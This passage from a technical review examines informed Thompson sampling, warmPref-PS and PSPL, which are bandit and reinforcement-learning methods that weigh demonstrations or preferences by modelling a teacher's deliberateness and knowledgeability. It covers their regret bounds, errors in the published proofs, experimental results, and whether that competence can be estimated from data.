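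In round $t$, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is a sum over arms, $\sum_a P_t(A^*=a)\,\Delta_t(a)$. Here $P_t(A^*=a)$ is the current probability that arm $a$ is best, and $\Delta_t(a)$ is how much its expected reward would rise if the learner found out that it was. The proof splits this sum into the arms inside $U$ and those outside. For the arms inside, the information-ratio argument goes through with the size of $U$ in place of $K$. For the arms outside, the proof assumes the largest possible loss, which matters little because the best arm is rarely among them. Theorem 4.4 adds the two parts:

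$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le\sqrt{T\,\mathbb E|U|\,\big(\ln\mathbb E|U|+\varepsilon\ln(K/\varepsilon)\big)}+C_1T\varepsilon .$$

$\mathbb E|U|$ is the average size of the set and $C_1$ limits the expected difference between the best and worst mean rewards.

In the earlier example with a thousand unrelated arms, 100,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the general bound was 18,600. If the demonstrations leave ten plausible arms, and those ten exclude the best arm once in 10,000 cases, the bound is about 1,530. If they exclude it once in a hundred cases, the bound is about 2,550, because the second term rises from 10 to 1,000 while the first barely changes.

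Two steps in the published proof need repair. The inequality behind the first term holds for rewards between 0 and 1, so Gaussian noise requires a larger constant. The argument for the second term applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. The term is still correct if the difference between the best and worst mean rewards is at most $C_1$ in every possible world. A Gaussian prior doesn't limit that difference, so the paper's value of $C_1$ has to change from $2\sqrt{2\ln K}$ to $2\sqrt{2\ln K+\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. Neither repair changes how the bound depends on the size of $U$.

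### What the bound says about competence

Theorem 4.7 applies this to $K$ independent arms with Gaussian priors. It takes as the informative set simply the arms that the teacher chose at least once. If $f_1$ bounds the probability that this set misses the best arm, and $f_2$ bounds its average size, then

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le\underbrace{\sqrt{T f_2\big(\ln f_2+f_1\ln(K/f_1)\big)}}_{\text{main term}}+\underbrace{2\sqrt{2\ln K}\;T f_1+4\sqrt{2\ln K}}_{\text{remainder}} .$$

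Competence enters through two quantities,

$$\alpha_1=K\min\Big\{\frac{\ln(T\beta)}{\beta},\,1\Big\},\qquad \alpha_2=\exp\Big(\frac{\beta\sqrt{2\ln(TK)}}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the price of the teacher's slips and $\alpha_2$ the price of its mistaken beliefs. They determine the two bounds:

$$f_1=\frac3T+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha_2\big(1+\alpha_1+\frac{\ln T}{\ln(1/\alpha_1)}+\frac{K}{T\beta}\big)}\Big)^{N},$$

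$$f_2=\min\Big\{1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2\frac{KN}{T\beta}+\frac1T,\;K\Big\}.$$

When a teacher rarely slips and knows the rewards almost exactly, $\alpha_1$ is near 0 and $\alpha_2$ is near 1. The set then shrinks to about one arm, and the chance of missing the best arm falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the main term approaches zero.

The remainder is the weak point because it contains $T f_1$, so for a fixed number of demonstrations it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose there are ten arms, 1,000 rounds and a teacher with exact knowledge and β = 200, who picks the better of two arms 98% of the time even when they differ by only 0.02. With ten demonstrations the bound is about 2,300, which is worse than the expected regret of about 1,540 from choosing at random. With 104 demonstrations it falls to about 55, well below the 152 that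 the general expression $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ gives. To keep the remainder small over longer runs, the number of demonstrations has to grow roughly as $(\ln T)^2$.

Much of this weakness comes from the analysis. A teacher that good would fail to show the best arm in ten demonstrations in far fewer than one case in 10,000, but the theorem allows for this in more than half of cases. When the set misses the best arm, the analysis also counts the full loss in every round, as if the learner could never find out. But the general bound for Thompson sampling still applies, so regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

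The dependence on λ is more troublesome. Because $\alpha_2$ contains β/λ, raising β at a fixed λ eventually makes the bound worse, and the bound approaches zero only if λ grows faster than β. If the teacher above has λ = 200, so that its belief about each arm is typically off by 0.005, $\alpha_2$ rises from 1 to 73. Keeping the remainder small then takes about 7,900 demonstrations, at which point the theorem no longer guarantees a set smaller than all ten arms. Part of the effect is real, because a very deliberate teacher with a false belief may choose only one arm, and the wrong one.

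The theorem also requires $K\ge\log_2 T$, a condition that Hao and colleagues hope to relax, and its formula makes sense only when $\alpha_1$ is below 1. With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, β must be at least 117 to keep $\alpha_1$ below 1.

Like the entropy bound, both theorems assume that the learner's model of the teacher is correct. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which biased records shifted the learner's starting beliefs, and Thompson sampling lost reward because it sampled from those beliefs.

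### The 2023 experiments

Hao and colleagues compared the uninformed, partially informed and informed learners on two kinds of simulated bandit: one with five independent arms, and a linear bandit with 20 arms in five dimensions. In each run, they drew the true rewards from the learner's prior, gave the teacher a belief with errors of size 1/λ, and had it produce ten demonstrations by the softmax rule. Each learner then played 1,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

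The partially informed learner did only slightly better than the uninformed one, and its regret hardly depended on how good the teacher was. This is expected, since a learner can collect ten rewards itself in ten rounds. The informed learner had much lower regret, and its advantage grew with β, both for a teacher with exact knowledge and for one with λ = 10. With β fixed at 5, the advantage shrank as the teacher's knowledge got worse. The paper plots these results without giving exact values.

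The experiments therefore support the claim that the teacher's choices are more useful than the rewards when demonstrations are few. They do not test Theorem 4.7, because its condition requires more than five arms at 1,000 rounds and it does not cover the linear bandit. The teacher in these runs also behaved exactly as the learner assumed, though the informed learner still performed better in further tests where its model of the teacher was wrong.

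To find out how much the perturbed loss distorts the posterior, Hao and colleagues compared a learner that uses this loss with one that uses a nearly exact posterior, computed on a fine grid of possible worlds. The two learners had very similar regret. The comparison covers only two dimensions because the grid grows too fast as dimensions are added. With 100 points per axis, it has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in five.

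### Problems with states

In many problems, unlike in a bandit, an action changes what the learner faces next. A move in a maze, for example, determines which moves are possible afterwards. The learner then needs a whole policy, and the value of an action includes the later rewards it makes possible. *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) extends the informed prior to problems of this kind that restart after a fixed number of steps. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023; latest version November 2026) treats a single unbroken run, where the aim is a high average reward per step.

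The teacher again follows a softmax rule, but it uses the long-run value $q(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$ instead of an arm's mean reward. The learner draws a possible world from its posterior, works out the best policy for that world, follows it for a stretch of steps called an episode, and then draws again.

The regret bound depends on ε, now the probability that the first policy the learner draws is not the best one. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T$ steps and $M$ episodes with lengths $T_k$, the bound is

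$$3\bar v+2\bar v\Big(\varepsilon M+\sqrt{\varepsilon S^2A\,T\,L}+\min\big\{\varepsilon T,\;SA\,\max_k T_k\,\log_2(\tfrac{T}{SA}+1)\big\}\Big),$$

where $\bar v$ limits how much the starting state can matter in the long run and $L$ collects logarithmic factors. Every term that grows with $T$ shrinks as ε does. If each episode is one step longer than the last, the whole bound grows only like $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms, even when ε is large. This avoids the linear remainder of the bandit theorem.

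To bound ε, Tang and colleagues use the fact that, given the demonstrations, the learner's first policy and the best policy have the same distribution, so ε is at most twice the error probability of any method of guessing the best policy from the demonstrations. They guess by majority vote, taking the teacher's most frequent action in each state. If the teacher knows the true values and picks the best action at least two-thirds of the time in every state, the vote fails with probability at most $S(1+1.06N)e^{-cN}$.

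However, the constant $c$ can be extremely small. For 25 states, two actions and β = 3, the published proof gives a value below $10^{-35}$, so the guarantee is useful only with more than $10^{35}$ recorded steps. The evidence that a few hundred steps are enough comes from experiments.

### Informed RLSVI and the RiverSwim results

The exact posterior is again too hard to compute, so Tang and colleagues minimise a perturbed loss. Their algorithm, informed RLSVI, builds on an existing method that explores by adding noise to its value estimates. The choice term has the same form as before. In place of the squared reward errors, the loss has squared errors of the form

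$$\big(r+z+\max_{a'}q(s',a')-q(s,a)-\tilde r\big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $z$ the added noise and $\tilde r$ a running estimate of the average reward. The learner estimates β together with the values. There is no λ and no separate vector for the teacher's belief, so the algorithm discounts the teacher's slips but not its mistaken beliefs.

The main test problem, RiverSwim, is a chain of states. One end gives a reward of 0.05 per step and is easy to reach. The other end gives 0.999 per step, but the learner reaches it only by moving against a current for a long time. In the 25-state version, each learner with demonstrations received 250 recorded steps from a teacher with β = 3. The table gives total regret after 100,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs, for this and other problems. ClusterRing is a ring of randomly generated regions that the learner must travel around,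 and the two Grid problems are small mazes. IMED-RL, a different algorithm, received the same data but does not model the teacher.

| Problem | RLSVI, no demonstrations | RLSVI, choices ignored | Informed RLSVI | IMED-RL, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim-6 | 11,700 | 2,200 | 180 | 59 |
| RiverSwim-25 | 38,600 | 33,500 | 108 | 314 |
| RiverSwim-50 | 38,600 | 38,700 | 137 | 1,100 |
| RiverSwim-100 | 38,500 | 38,600 | 202 | 4,600 |
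| ClusterRing-10 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 213 | 2,000 |
| Grid4Room | 6,300 | 3,200 | 161 | 70 |
| Grid2Room | 4,700 | 3,400 | 760 | 138 |

Regret here is the reward lost over the whole run. The best policy in RiverSwim-25 earns about 0.43 per step, because the current keeps pushing the learner away from the large reward. A learner that earned nothing would have a regret of about 42,800, and one that settled for the small reward would have about 37,800. RLSVI without demonstrations did slightly worse than settling for the small reward. Informed RLSVI had a regret of 108, or 0.25% of what the best policy would earn.

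Modelling the teacher's competence cut RLSVI's regret from 33,500 to 108, a factor of about 310. This comparison isolates the value of the choices within one algorithm, but much of the reduction reflects how badly RLSVI explores this chain. IMED-RL, given the same demonstrations, had about 3 times the regret of informed RLSVI, rising to 8 times with 50 states and 23 times with 100, where exploration is harder. In the shortest chain and both mazes, IMED-RL had lower regret than informed RLSVI. It hardly needed the demonstrations in the mazes, where its regret without them was 72 and 145.

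In these problems, unlike in a bandit, it matters how long the learner acts on one drawn world before drawing another. In Tang and colleagues' tests on RiverSwim-50, regret averaged about 14,600 when the learner drew a new world at every step, compared with 220 when it kept each world for an episode of 100 steps. A learner that keeps changing its plan has trouble making a long journey against the current. In the smaller maze, where journeys are short, drawing a new world at every step gave the lowest regret.

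The amount of data mattered even more. With 300 recorded steps in RiverSwim-50, regret was about 200, and more data did not reduce it further. With 200 steps, regret averaged about 4,500 and varied widely between runs. With only 100 steps, it was 42,800 in nearly every run, so the informed learner earned almost nothing and did worse than a learner with no demonstrations. This is probably because the teacher rarely reaches the large reward within 100 steps, so the records lead the learner to leave the small reward without any data on what lies at the other end.

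## Using preferences: comparisons from a weak rater

Much of the human feedback used to train language models consists of preferences between two answers rather than demonstrations. Agnihotri and colleagues adapted informed Thompson sampling to preferences in 2024. Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, starts with a fixed set of past comparisons and then receives a numerical reward for each arm it chooses.

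### Old comparisons, new scores

In fine-tuning, human raters compare a model's outputs in large batches, because asking them one question at a time during training is expensive. During training, the scores come from a reward model (a second model trained to predict the raters' judgments) or from a single user the system is adapting to.

The mathematics fits online rewards from a single user better than rewards from a reward model. warmPref-PS assumes that every online reward is the true value of the arm plus independent noise. A reward model trained on the raters' comparisons is likely to repeat their mistakes, and more of its scores would not correct them. But if the aim is to please a single user, that user's own scores are the truth by definition. In that case, λ measures how close the population's taste is to the user's.

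Under this reading, the old comparisons provide only limited information about the user, however many there are. Suppose the arms are independent and the learner has enough comparisons to determine the population's value for every arm exactly. Each value predicts the user's own with an error of variance $1/\lambda^2$. If one score from the user has noise of variance 1, the population's data are as informative as $\lambda^2$ scores per arm, or one score at λ = 1 and 100 at λ = 10.

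### The rater and the informed prior

The rater prefers arm $a$ to arm $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b \mid \vartheta)=\frac{e^{\beta\langle a,\vartheta\rangle}}{e^{\beta\langle a,\vartheta\rangle}+e^{\beta\langle b,\vartheta\rangle}},\qquad \vartheta\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\,I/\lambda^2).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, with the rater's belief $\vartheta$ in place of the true $\theta$. It is also the softmax rule for a choice between two arms, so β and λ keep their meanings. If $w_n$ is the winner and $l_n$ the loser of the $n$th comparison, the informed prior is

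$$P(\theta\mid D_0)\;\propto\;\nu_0(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(w_n\succ l_n\mid\theta).$$

Agnihotri and colleagues assume that a fixed distribution μ determines which arms the rater sees, whatever the rewards are. Under this assumption, the selection of arms in the data carries no information about the rewards, although Agnihotri and colleagues remark that it does.

A comparison is weaker evidence than a demonstration. Suppose one of five arms has a mean reward of 1, the others have 0, and a fully informed rater has β = 2. If the rater prefers arm 1 to arm 2, the probability that arm 1 is the good one rises from 0.20 to 0.35, and the probability for arm 2 falls to 0.05. Arms 3, 4 and 5 stay at exactly 0.20, since the rater was not asked about them. If the same rater had picked arm 1 from all five, its probability would have risen to 0.65, and the other four would have fallen to 0.09 each.

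From there, warmPref-PS works the way informed Thompson sampling does with demonstrations. Its perturbed loss gives each comparison a random weight of 0 or 1, so each draw uses only about half of them.

### How many comparisons settle a choice between two arms

For two arms and a rater with exact knowledge, Corollary 4.3 states how many comparisons are enough to identify the better arm with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If $g$ is the gap between the mean rewards and $p_0$ the prior probability of the arm that is in fact better, the condition is

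$$N>\frac{\ln\big[(1/\varepsilon-1)(1/p_0-1)\big]}{\beta g}.$$

With a neutral prior, a gap of 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is $(\ln 19)/2\approx1.5$, so two comparisons should give 95% certainty.

Two comparisons from this rater don't identify the better arm more often than one. The rater is right 88% of the time, so two comparisons are both right in 78% of cases, disagree in 21% and are both wrong in 1%. A learner that guesses when they disagree finds the better arm 88% of the time, the same as after one comparison. A majority vote over three comparisons raises this to 96%.

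The explanation is in Appendix A.1 of the paper, where the proof takes the probability of the whole dataset to be the probability that the rater prefers the same arm $N$ times. The result therefore covers only the case where all comparisons agree. Two comparisons that agree do give odds of $e^4$, about 55 to 1. In general, however, the exponent depends on wins minus losses, so the formula gives the lead one arm needs over the other.

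The error is larger for a careless rater. At β = 0.5 the formula gives six comparisons, which identify the better arm only 72% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 40 comparisons. When β is small, halving it doubles the formula's result but roughly quadruples the number of comparisons the learner needs.

Theorem 4.2 extends the result to $K$ arms by requiring enough comparisons of every pair, and it has the same error. It is also very loose in another way. For ten equally likely arms and ε = 0.05, it requires more than 4,600 comparisons even if one per pair would be enough, while about 300 random comparisons would cover all 45 pairs with 95% probability.

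### The informative set and the regret bound

The regret bound relies on an informative set, as it did for demonstrations. Agnihotri and colleagues include every arm except those that appeared in comparisons and lost all of them. Unseen arms must stay in the set because, as in the five-arm example, the data contain no evidence against them. A single win is enough to keep an arm because a careless rater will sometimes mark even the best arm as the worse of two.

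Theorem 4.6 then bounds the Bayesian regret of warmPref-PS by

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{Tf_2\big(\ln f_2+f_1\ln(K/f_1)\big)}}_{\text{main term}}+2\sqrt{2\ln K}\;T\Big(\tilde f_1+\frac1T\Big).$$

Here $f_1=\tilde f_1+1/T$ is meant to limit the probability that the set misses the best arm, and $f_2$ its average size. With $\delta=\min\{\ln(T\beta)/\beta,\,1\}$ for the effect of slips and $\kappa=\sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt d\,T)}/\lambda$ for that of mistaken beliefs,

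$$\tilde f_1=\big(1+e^{\beta((K-1)\delta-\kappa)}\big)^{-N}+(1-\mu_{\min})^{2N},$$

$$f_2=\min\Big\{(K\delta)^2+\frac{NK}{T\beta}\big(1+e^{K\delta-\beta\kappa}\big)^{-N}+\frac2T,\;K\Big\},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of drawing the least common arm.

The second term of the bound stays small only if $\tilde f_1$ is about $1/T$ or less. This requires at least about $\ln T/(2\mu_{\min})$ comparisons, or about 22 for ten equally likely arms and 100 rounds, and about 5,750 for a thousand arms and 100,000 rounds. Because this number grows with $T$, a fixed dataset cannot keep the term small indefinitely, as was also true of demonstrations.

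The real requirement can be higher, because the proof assumes that the best arm is in every comparison. With ten arms and random pairs, it appears in only one comparison in five. If the rater picks it 60% of the time when it appears, the informative set misses it in 6.6% of cases after 20 comparisons. The proof's reasoning gives only about 1.5%, which is the chance that the best arm never appears plus a $0.4^{20}$ chance (about one in 90 million) that it loses every comparison.

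The formula for $f_2$ has a worse problem: it can limit the set's average size to less than one arm, although the set always contains at least one. Suppose a perfect rater judges random pairs of ten arms. Every arm except the worst can beat another, so the set contains 7.4 arms on average after 20 comparisons and approaches nine with more data. But for 20 comparisons, 100 rounds, exact knowledge and β = 1,000, the formula limits the average to 0.03 arms, which makes the main term the square root of a negative number. Theorem 4.6 is therefore wrong as published, and so is the argument that the main term vanishes as the rater approaches perfection.

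The idea behind it still works with a different set of arms. For a perfect rater, the arms that have never lost a comparison always include the best one, and after 20 comparisons about 2.7 of them remain on average. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hao and colleagues' general theorem then bounds regret over 100 rounds at about 16, against 48 without any data. A careless rater would require a less strict set, such as the few arms with the highest posterior probability of being the best. The algorithm doesn't need to change, since the set appears only in the analysis.

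### What the experiments show

Agnihotri and colleagues tested warmPref-PS on simulated linear bandits and averaged the results over five runs. Their default settings were ten arms in four dimensions, 100 rounds, 20 comparisons, β = 10 and λ = 100. At these settings the published bound is about 60, which is higher than the 48 for a learner with no data, so the case for the algorithm depends on the measurements.

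The main baselines were Thompson sampling without the comparisons, LinTS (another version of Thompson sampling for linear bandits), and a hybrid based on direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The hybrid turned that policy into reward estimates, then updated them online while making 16% of its choices at random. warmPref-PS had the lowest regret, and its regret fell as β, λ or the number of comparisons rose. With a rater the paper calls "mediocre", at β = 5, five comparisons cut regret by 25 to 50%.

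In a further test the number of dimensions and the correlation between arms varied. The table gives total regret, with the printed spread.

| Dimensions | Correlation | Thompson sampling, no comparisons | LinTS | warmPref-PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 58.2 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 0.6 | 32.7 ± 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 61.4 ± 1.2 | 56.3 ± 1.0 | 34.0 ± 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 60.4 ± 0.8 | 55.7 ± 0.4 | 34.1 ± 3.1 |
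| 5 | 0.8 | 64.2 ± 1.6 | 59.6 ± 1.4 | 34.8 ± 2.9 |

Five comparisons could matter so much over 100 rounds because this rater is better than "mediocre" suggests. With reward noise of variance 1, which the algorithm assumes, one comparison of two nearly equal arms by a rater with β = 5 carries as much information about the gap as 12.5 rewards from each arm. Five such comparisons could carry as much information as 125 rewards, more than the learner collects in the whole run. A rater with β = 0.5 would provide a hundredth of that. The default λ = 100 is also generous, since the rater's belief about each component of $\theta$ is then off by only about 0.01.

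Five runs are enough to establish a difference as large as the one in the table, where warmPref-PS lowers regret by about 45% and the runs vary by only a few points. They are too few to support finer claims. For example, the paper reports that warmPref-PS degrades less than the other algorithms as dimension and correlation rise, but its regret rises by 2.1 between the first row and the last, which is within its own spread. Five runs also can't rule out occasional severe failures. A failure that occurs in one run in ten would be absent from all five 59% of the time, and a confident rater with a false belief could cause such a failure.

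Agnihotri and colleagues knew of no earlier method that combined old preferences with new numerical rewards. *Learning Across the Gap* also studies this combination and the reverse, where the learner has old rewards and receives comparisons online.

### PSPL: finding the best policy by the end

Regret includes the loss from every poor choice the learner makes along the way. When a company fine-tunes a model before release, poor outputs during training may matter little compared with the quality of the final model. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025; published at AISTATS 2026) presents an algorithm called PSPL, which is designed to minimise simple regret, the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner finally delivers.

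PSPL handles problems with states, where the learner knows neither the rewards nor how actions lead from one state to the next. The rater compares two trajectories, each a complete record of the states and actions in one episode. For example, a trajectory could be a conversation of several turns, which a user may be able to judge only as a whole. The learner never receives a numerical reward, so it learns about rewards only from comparisons, both old and new.

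1. It builds an informed prior over the rewards from the old comparisons, and one over the transitions between states from the moves recorded in them.
2. It draws two possible worlds independently from its current beliefs and works out the best policy in each.
3. It runs each policy for one episode and asks the rater which trajectory was better.
4. It updates its beliefs about rewards and transitions, then returns to step 2.

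After the last episode, it delivers the policy that is best in the most probable world.

Two draws serve this aim better than one because the rater then tends to compare two plausible candidates. In a bandit with two arms, though, once the learner is 90% sure of A, the draws select the same arm 82% of the time (A 81%, B 1%), and comparing an arm with itself is useless. Top-two Thompson sampling, the method that inspired PSPL, avoids this by redrawing the second world until it favours a different arm. The waste is smaller in problems with states, where two episodes under the same policy can still turn out differently.

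### How the rater's competence limits PSPL

PSPL uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a trajectory's features in place of an arm's, so β and λ determine how much weight the learner gives each comparison. The recorded transitions are equally useful whoever did the rating, because they show how the environment behaves.

A rater's mistaken belief does more harm in PSPL than in warmPref-PS, because PSPL has no numerical rewards to correct it. In the two-world example, a rater who never slips but has λ = 1 believes the wrong arm is best 24% of the time. If that rater answers every question, PSPL will return the wrong arm in those cases no matter how many episodes it runs, and its simple regret will average 0.24.

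The paper's guarantee contradicts this. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $K$ online episodes, Theorem 4.4 states that with probability at least $1-3\delta_1$,

$$\text{simple regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,S^2AH^3\ln(2KSA/\delta_1)}{2K\big(1+\ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}\big)-\ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}}}.$$

The factor $\delta_2$ is meant to limit the chance that the old data point to the wrong policy. The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt K$, so it goes to zero for a rater with any fixed λ that meets the theorem's conditions, including the one above. The proof goes wrong where it compares the sampled world with the real one. The two can differ in their rewards and transitions, but the proof accounts only for the transitions. A bandit has no transitions to learn, so the proof omits the only way the two worlds can differ there, which is in their rewards.

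The way λ enters the guarantee is wrong as well. $\delta_2$ depends on a limit on the rater's error rate,

$$\gamma=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\beta B\sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt d\,N)}}{\lambda}-\beta g_{\min}\Big)+\frac1N,$$

where $B$ limits the size of a trajectory's features and $g_{\min}$ is the smallest reward gap in the old comparisons. The first term in the exponent should be positive, but its sign flips during the proof. As printed, the formula favours ignorance: with β = 3, $B=g_{\min}=1$, $d=2$ and ten comparisons, it allows an error rate of 0.15 for a rater with exact knowledge and 0.10 for one with λ = 1. With the correct sign, the limit for the second rater exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

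The evidence that modelling competence helps PSPL is therefore experimental. Agnihotri and colleagues tested it on RiverSwim, the chain with a current, and on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Higher β, higher λ and more old comparisons each reduced simple regret over five runs. With 1,000 old comparisons, β = 10 and λ = 50, PSPL also beat two earlier algorithms that learn from comparisons of trajectories, Dueling Posterior Sampling and LPbRL. LPbRL cannot use the old data and started without it, so only Dueling Posterior Sampling started with the same data as PSPL.

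A last test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of more than 500,000 human choices between two images generated from the same prompt. The image model turned noise into an image in 50 steps, which Agnihotri and colleagues treated as one trajectory. For the sample prompts in the paper, PSPL's final images had a higher reward than those of Dueling Posterior Sampling. That reward is estimated from features of the images and the steps that produced them, so it remains unknown whether people would prefer PSPL's images.

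## Whether competence can be estimated from data

Informed Thompson sampling and warmPref-PS both need values for β and λ before they can weigh a teacher's data, but these values are seldom known for real teachers. Very different teachers can produce the same record of choices, so every estimate of competence from that record also relies on something else, such as observed rewards, a known price, other teachers or an assumption.

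### What choices alone leave open

The softmax rule depends on β and the rewards only through their product. A fully informed teacher with β = 2 picks the better of two arms 73% of the time when their rewards differ by 0.5. A teacher with β = 0.5 picks the better arm equally often when the rewards differ by 2. The learner cannot tell these two cases apart, however many choices between the two arms it sees.

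A prior on the rewards helps with the scale, since it describes how far apart arms usually are, but it does not separate β from λ. Suppose the arms are independent and their mean rewards come from a Gaussian with variance 1. The teacher's belief about an arm then has variance $1+1/\lambda^2$. The choices depend only on β times that belief, which has variance $\beta^2(1+1/\lambda^2)$. This is 4 for a teacher with exact knowledge and β = 2, and also 4 for one with λ = 1 and β ≈ 1.41. The two teachers produce any record of choices with the same probability, so a learner cannot tell them apart from their choices alone, even though with two arms the second teacher favours the wrong one a quarter of the time.

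Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A teacher that always picks A may want high rewards and know that A is best, want low rewards when B is best, or pick A out of habit whatever the rewards are. Watching the same teacher in more environments may not show which explanation is right.

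Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify a person's goals and competence. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function. A small addition to the program for a sensible account of a person reverses the sign of both, which gives an account with the opposite goals and the same behaviour. Accounts in which the person acts from habit are among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer than these, and support this with informal arguments. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which it cannot derive from observation.

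The model with β and λ contains two such assumptions. β cannot be negative, so the teacher never aims for low rewards, and the Gaussian ties the teacher's beliefs to the truth. This leaves the narrower problem of estimating β and λ. A bandit learner also has the advantage of seeing rewards, while Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour.

### A known difference supplies the scale

If a fully informed teacher picks the better of two arms with probability $P$ and their mean rewards differ by a known gap $g$, then

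$$\beta=\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The learner can estimate the gap from its own pulls. After 50 pulls of each arm, with noise of variance 1, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2. If the estimate is 1 and the teacher picks the better arm 88% of the time, varying the gap by one standard error either way puts β between about 1.7 and 2.5. By then the learner hardly needs the teacher's opinion of these two arms, but the estimate of β is useful for arms it has not yet tried, or for the next problem with the same teacher.

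Money can serve the same purpose. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people compare options that come with known payments, and each person has their own β. Suppose someone picks A over B 88% of the time, but only 73% once B comes with a payment of 0.5. The payment lowers the log odds from 2 to 1, so β is 2 and the person values A at 1 more than B.

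*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates β for several teachers who share the same utilities but differ in how noisily they report them. If all the teachers compare the same pair of items, the log odds of their answers give the ratios between their βs, even when the difference in utility between the items is unknown. For example, a teacher who prefers the better item 88% of the time has about four times the β of one who prefers it 62% of the time. Calculating the βs themselves requires a pair whose difference in utility is known.

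The test used two simulated teachers, with β = 0.01 and β = 1, and a learner that acted at random for 1,000 steps. The estimates were rescaled so that the larger was 1. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, a typical error of about 0.25, or 25 times the smaller β. The procedure can therefore distinguish a nearly random teacher from a much better one, but the test does not show that it measures a weak teacher's β precisely.

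Freedman and colleagues also apply the method to vaccine trials, where the "teachers" are three ways of detecting COVID-19. They treat a test's sensitivity as the probability that it "prefers" a healthy patient to an infected one. The published values of β are 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. These are the log odds of accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%, so they are correct only if the utilities of the two patients differ by 1. In the simulation, the utilities run from 0.5 for a fever to 8 for no symptoms. With a gap of 7.5, even the survey is right 94% of the time. Freedman and colleagues seem not to have divided the log odds by the gap, which makes the simulated tests far more reliable than the real ones.

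### Two estimators of deliberateness

Hao and colleagues propose two ways to estimate β from the demonstrations before the first round. One is maximum likelihood, in which the learner fits the rewards in the demonstrations by regularised least squares, treats the fitted values as the teacher's belief, and finds the β that makes the teacher's choices most probable.

Suppose a teacher picks arm A seven times, for an average reward of 1.1, and arm B three times, for an average of −0.1. With a regulariser equivalent to one extra reward of zero for each arm, the estimated mean rewards are 0.96 and −0.08, a gap of 1.04. Dividing the log odds of the choices, $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$, by this gap gives an estimate of 0.82 for β. But an average of only three rewards is a noisy estimate of B's mean. If luck had raised that average to 0.6, as it easily could, the estimate of β would have doubled to 1.65.

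The method performs poorly for a very deliberate teacher because the data become unbalanced. Suppose there are five arms and the teacher picks A all ten times, for an average reward of 1. The estimate for A is 0.91, and the regulariser leaves the other four at zero. The likelihood then keeps rising with β, so β has no finite estimate. If A is the best arm but its rewards average −0.5, A appears worse than the four arms with no data. The best fit is then β = 0, and the learner would classify a flawless teacher as random. In a linear bandit the arms share features, but ten pulls of one arm still give information about θ in only one direction.

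The other estimator is $\hat\beta=c/H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's choices and $c$ is a constant the user sets by hand. Careless teachers spread their choices over more arms, which raises the entropy and lowers the estimate. In the two-world example, a fully informed teacher with β = 2 has an entropy of 0.37, so $c=0.73$ gives the right answer. With the same constant, a teacher with β = 0.5 gets an estimate of 1.10, and one who chooses at random gets 1.05. No constant can fix this, because the entropy never exceeds $\ln K$, so the estimate never reaches zero. The formula also ignores rewards, so a teacher who always picks the same wrong arm gets an infinite estimate.

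Hao and colleagues tested both estimators on a linear bandit with a teacher who had exact knowledge. Regret was higher with an estimated β than with the true one, but still well below that of a learner without demonstrations. The maximum likelihood estimator did badly when β was large. Agnihotri and colleagues report the same ordering of regret for warmPref-PS with λ = 10,000. They estimate β separately from the unknown belief because the two are multiplied together, so fitting both at once would make the loss non-convex. Both papers give these results as plots. Neither test includes a teacher with seriously mistaken beliefs.

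Both estimators also work less well with preferences than with demonstrations. Comparisons contain no rewards for least squares to fit, so maximum likelihood needs another way to set the scale of the rewards. Agnihotri and colleagues compute entropy from the arms that occur in the dataset, but the rater does not choose those arms. Counting only the winners would help a little. With random pairs of ten arms, the winners' entropy is 2.30 for a random rater and 2.05 for a perfect one, so the two estimates of β would differ by only 12%. The low regret in this test probably shows that the algorithm tolerates a rough value of β, not that the entropy method measures β.

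### Why knowledgeability is harder to estimate

Hao and colleagues call λ "not quite 'estimable'" from a single environment, because even a learner that knew the true rewards θ and the teacher's belief ϑ would have only one such pair to estimate it from. They warn that the variance of the estimate could be infinite. Their algorithm therefore takes λ as an input.

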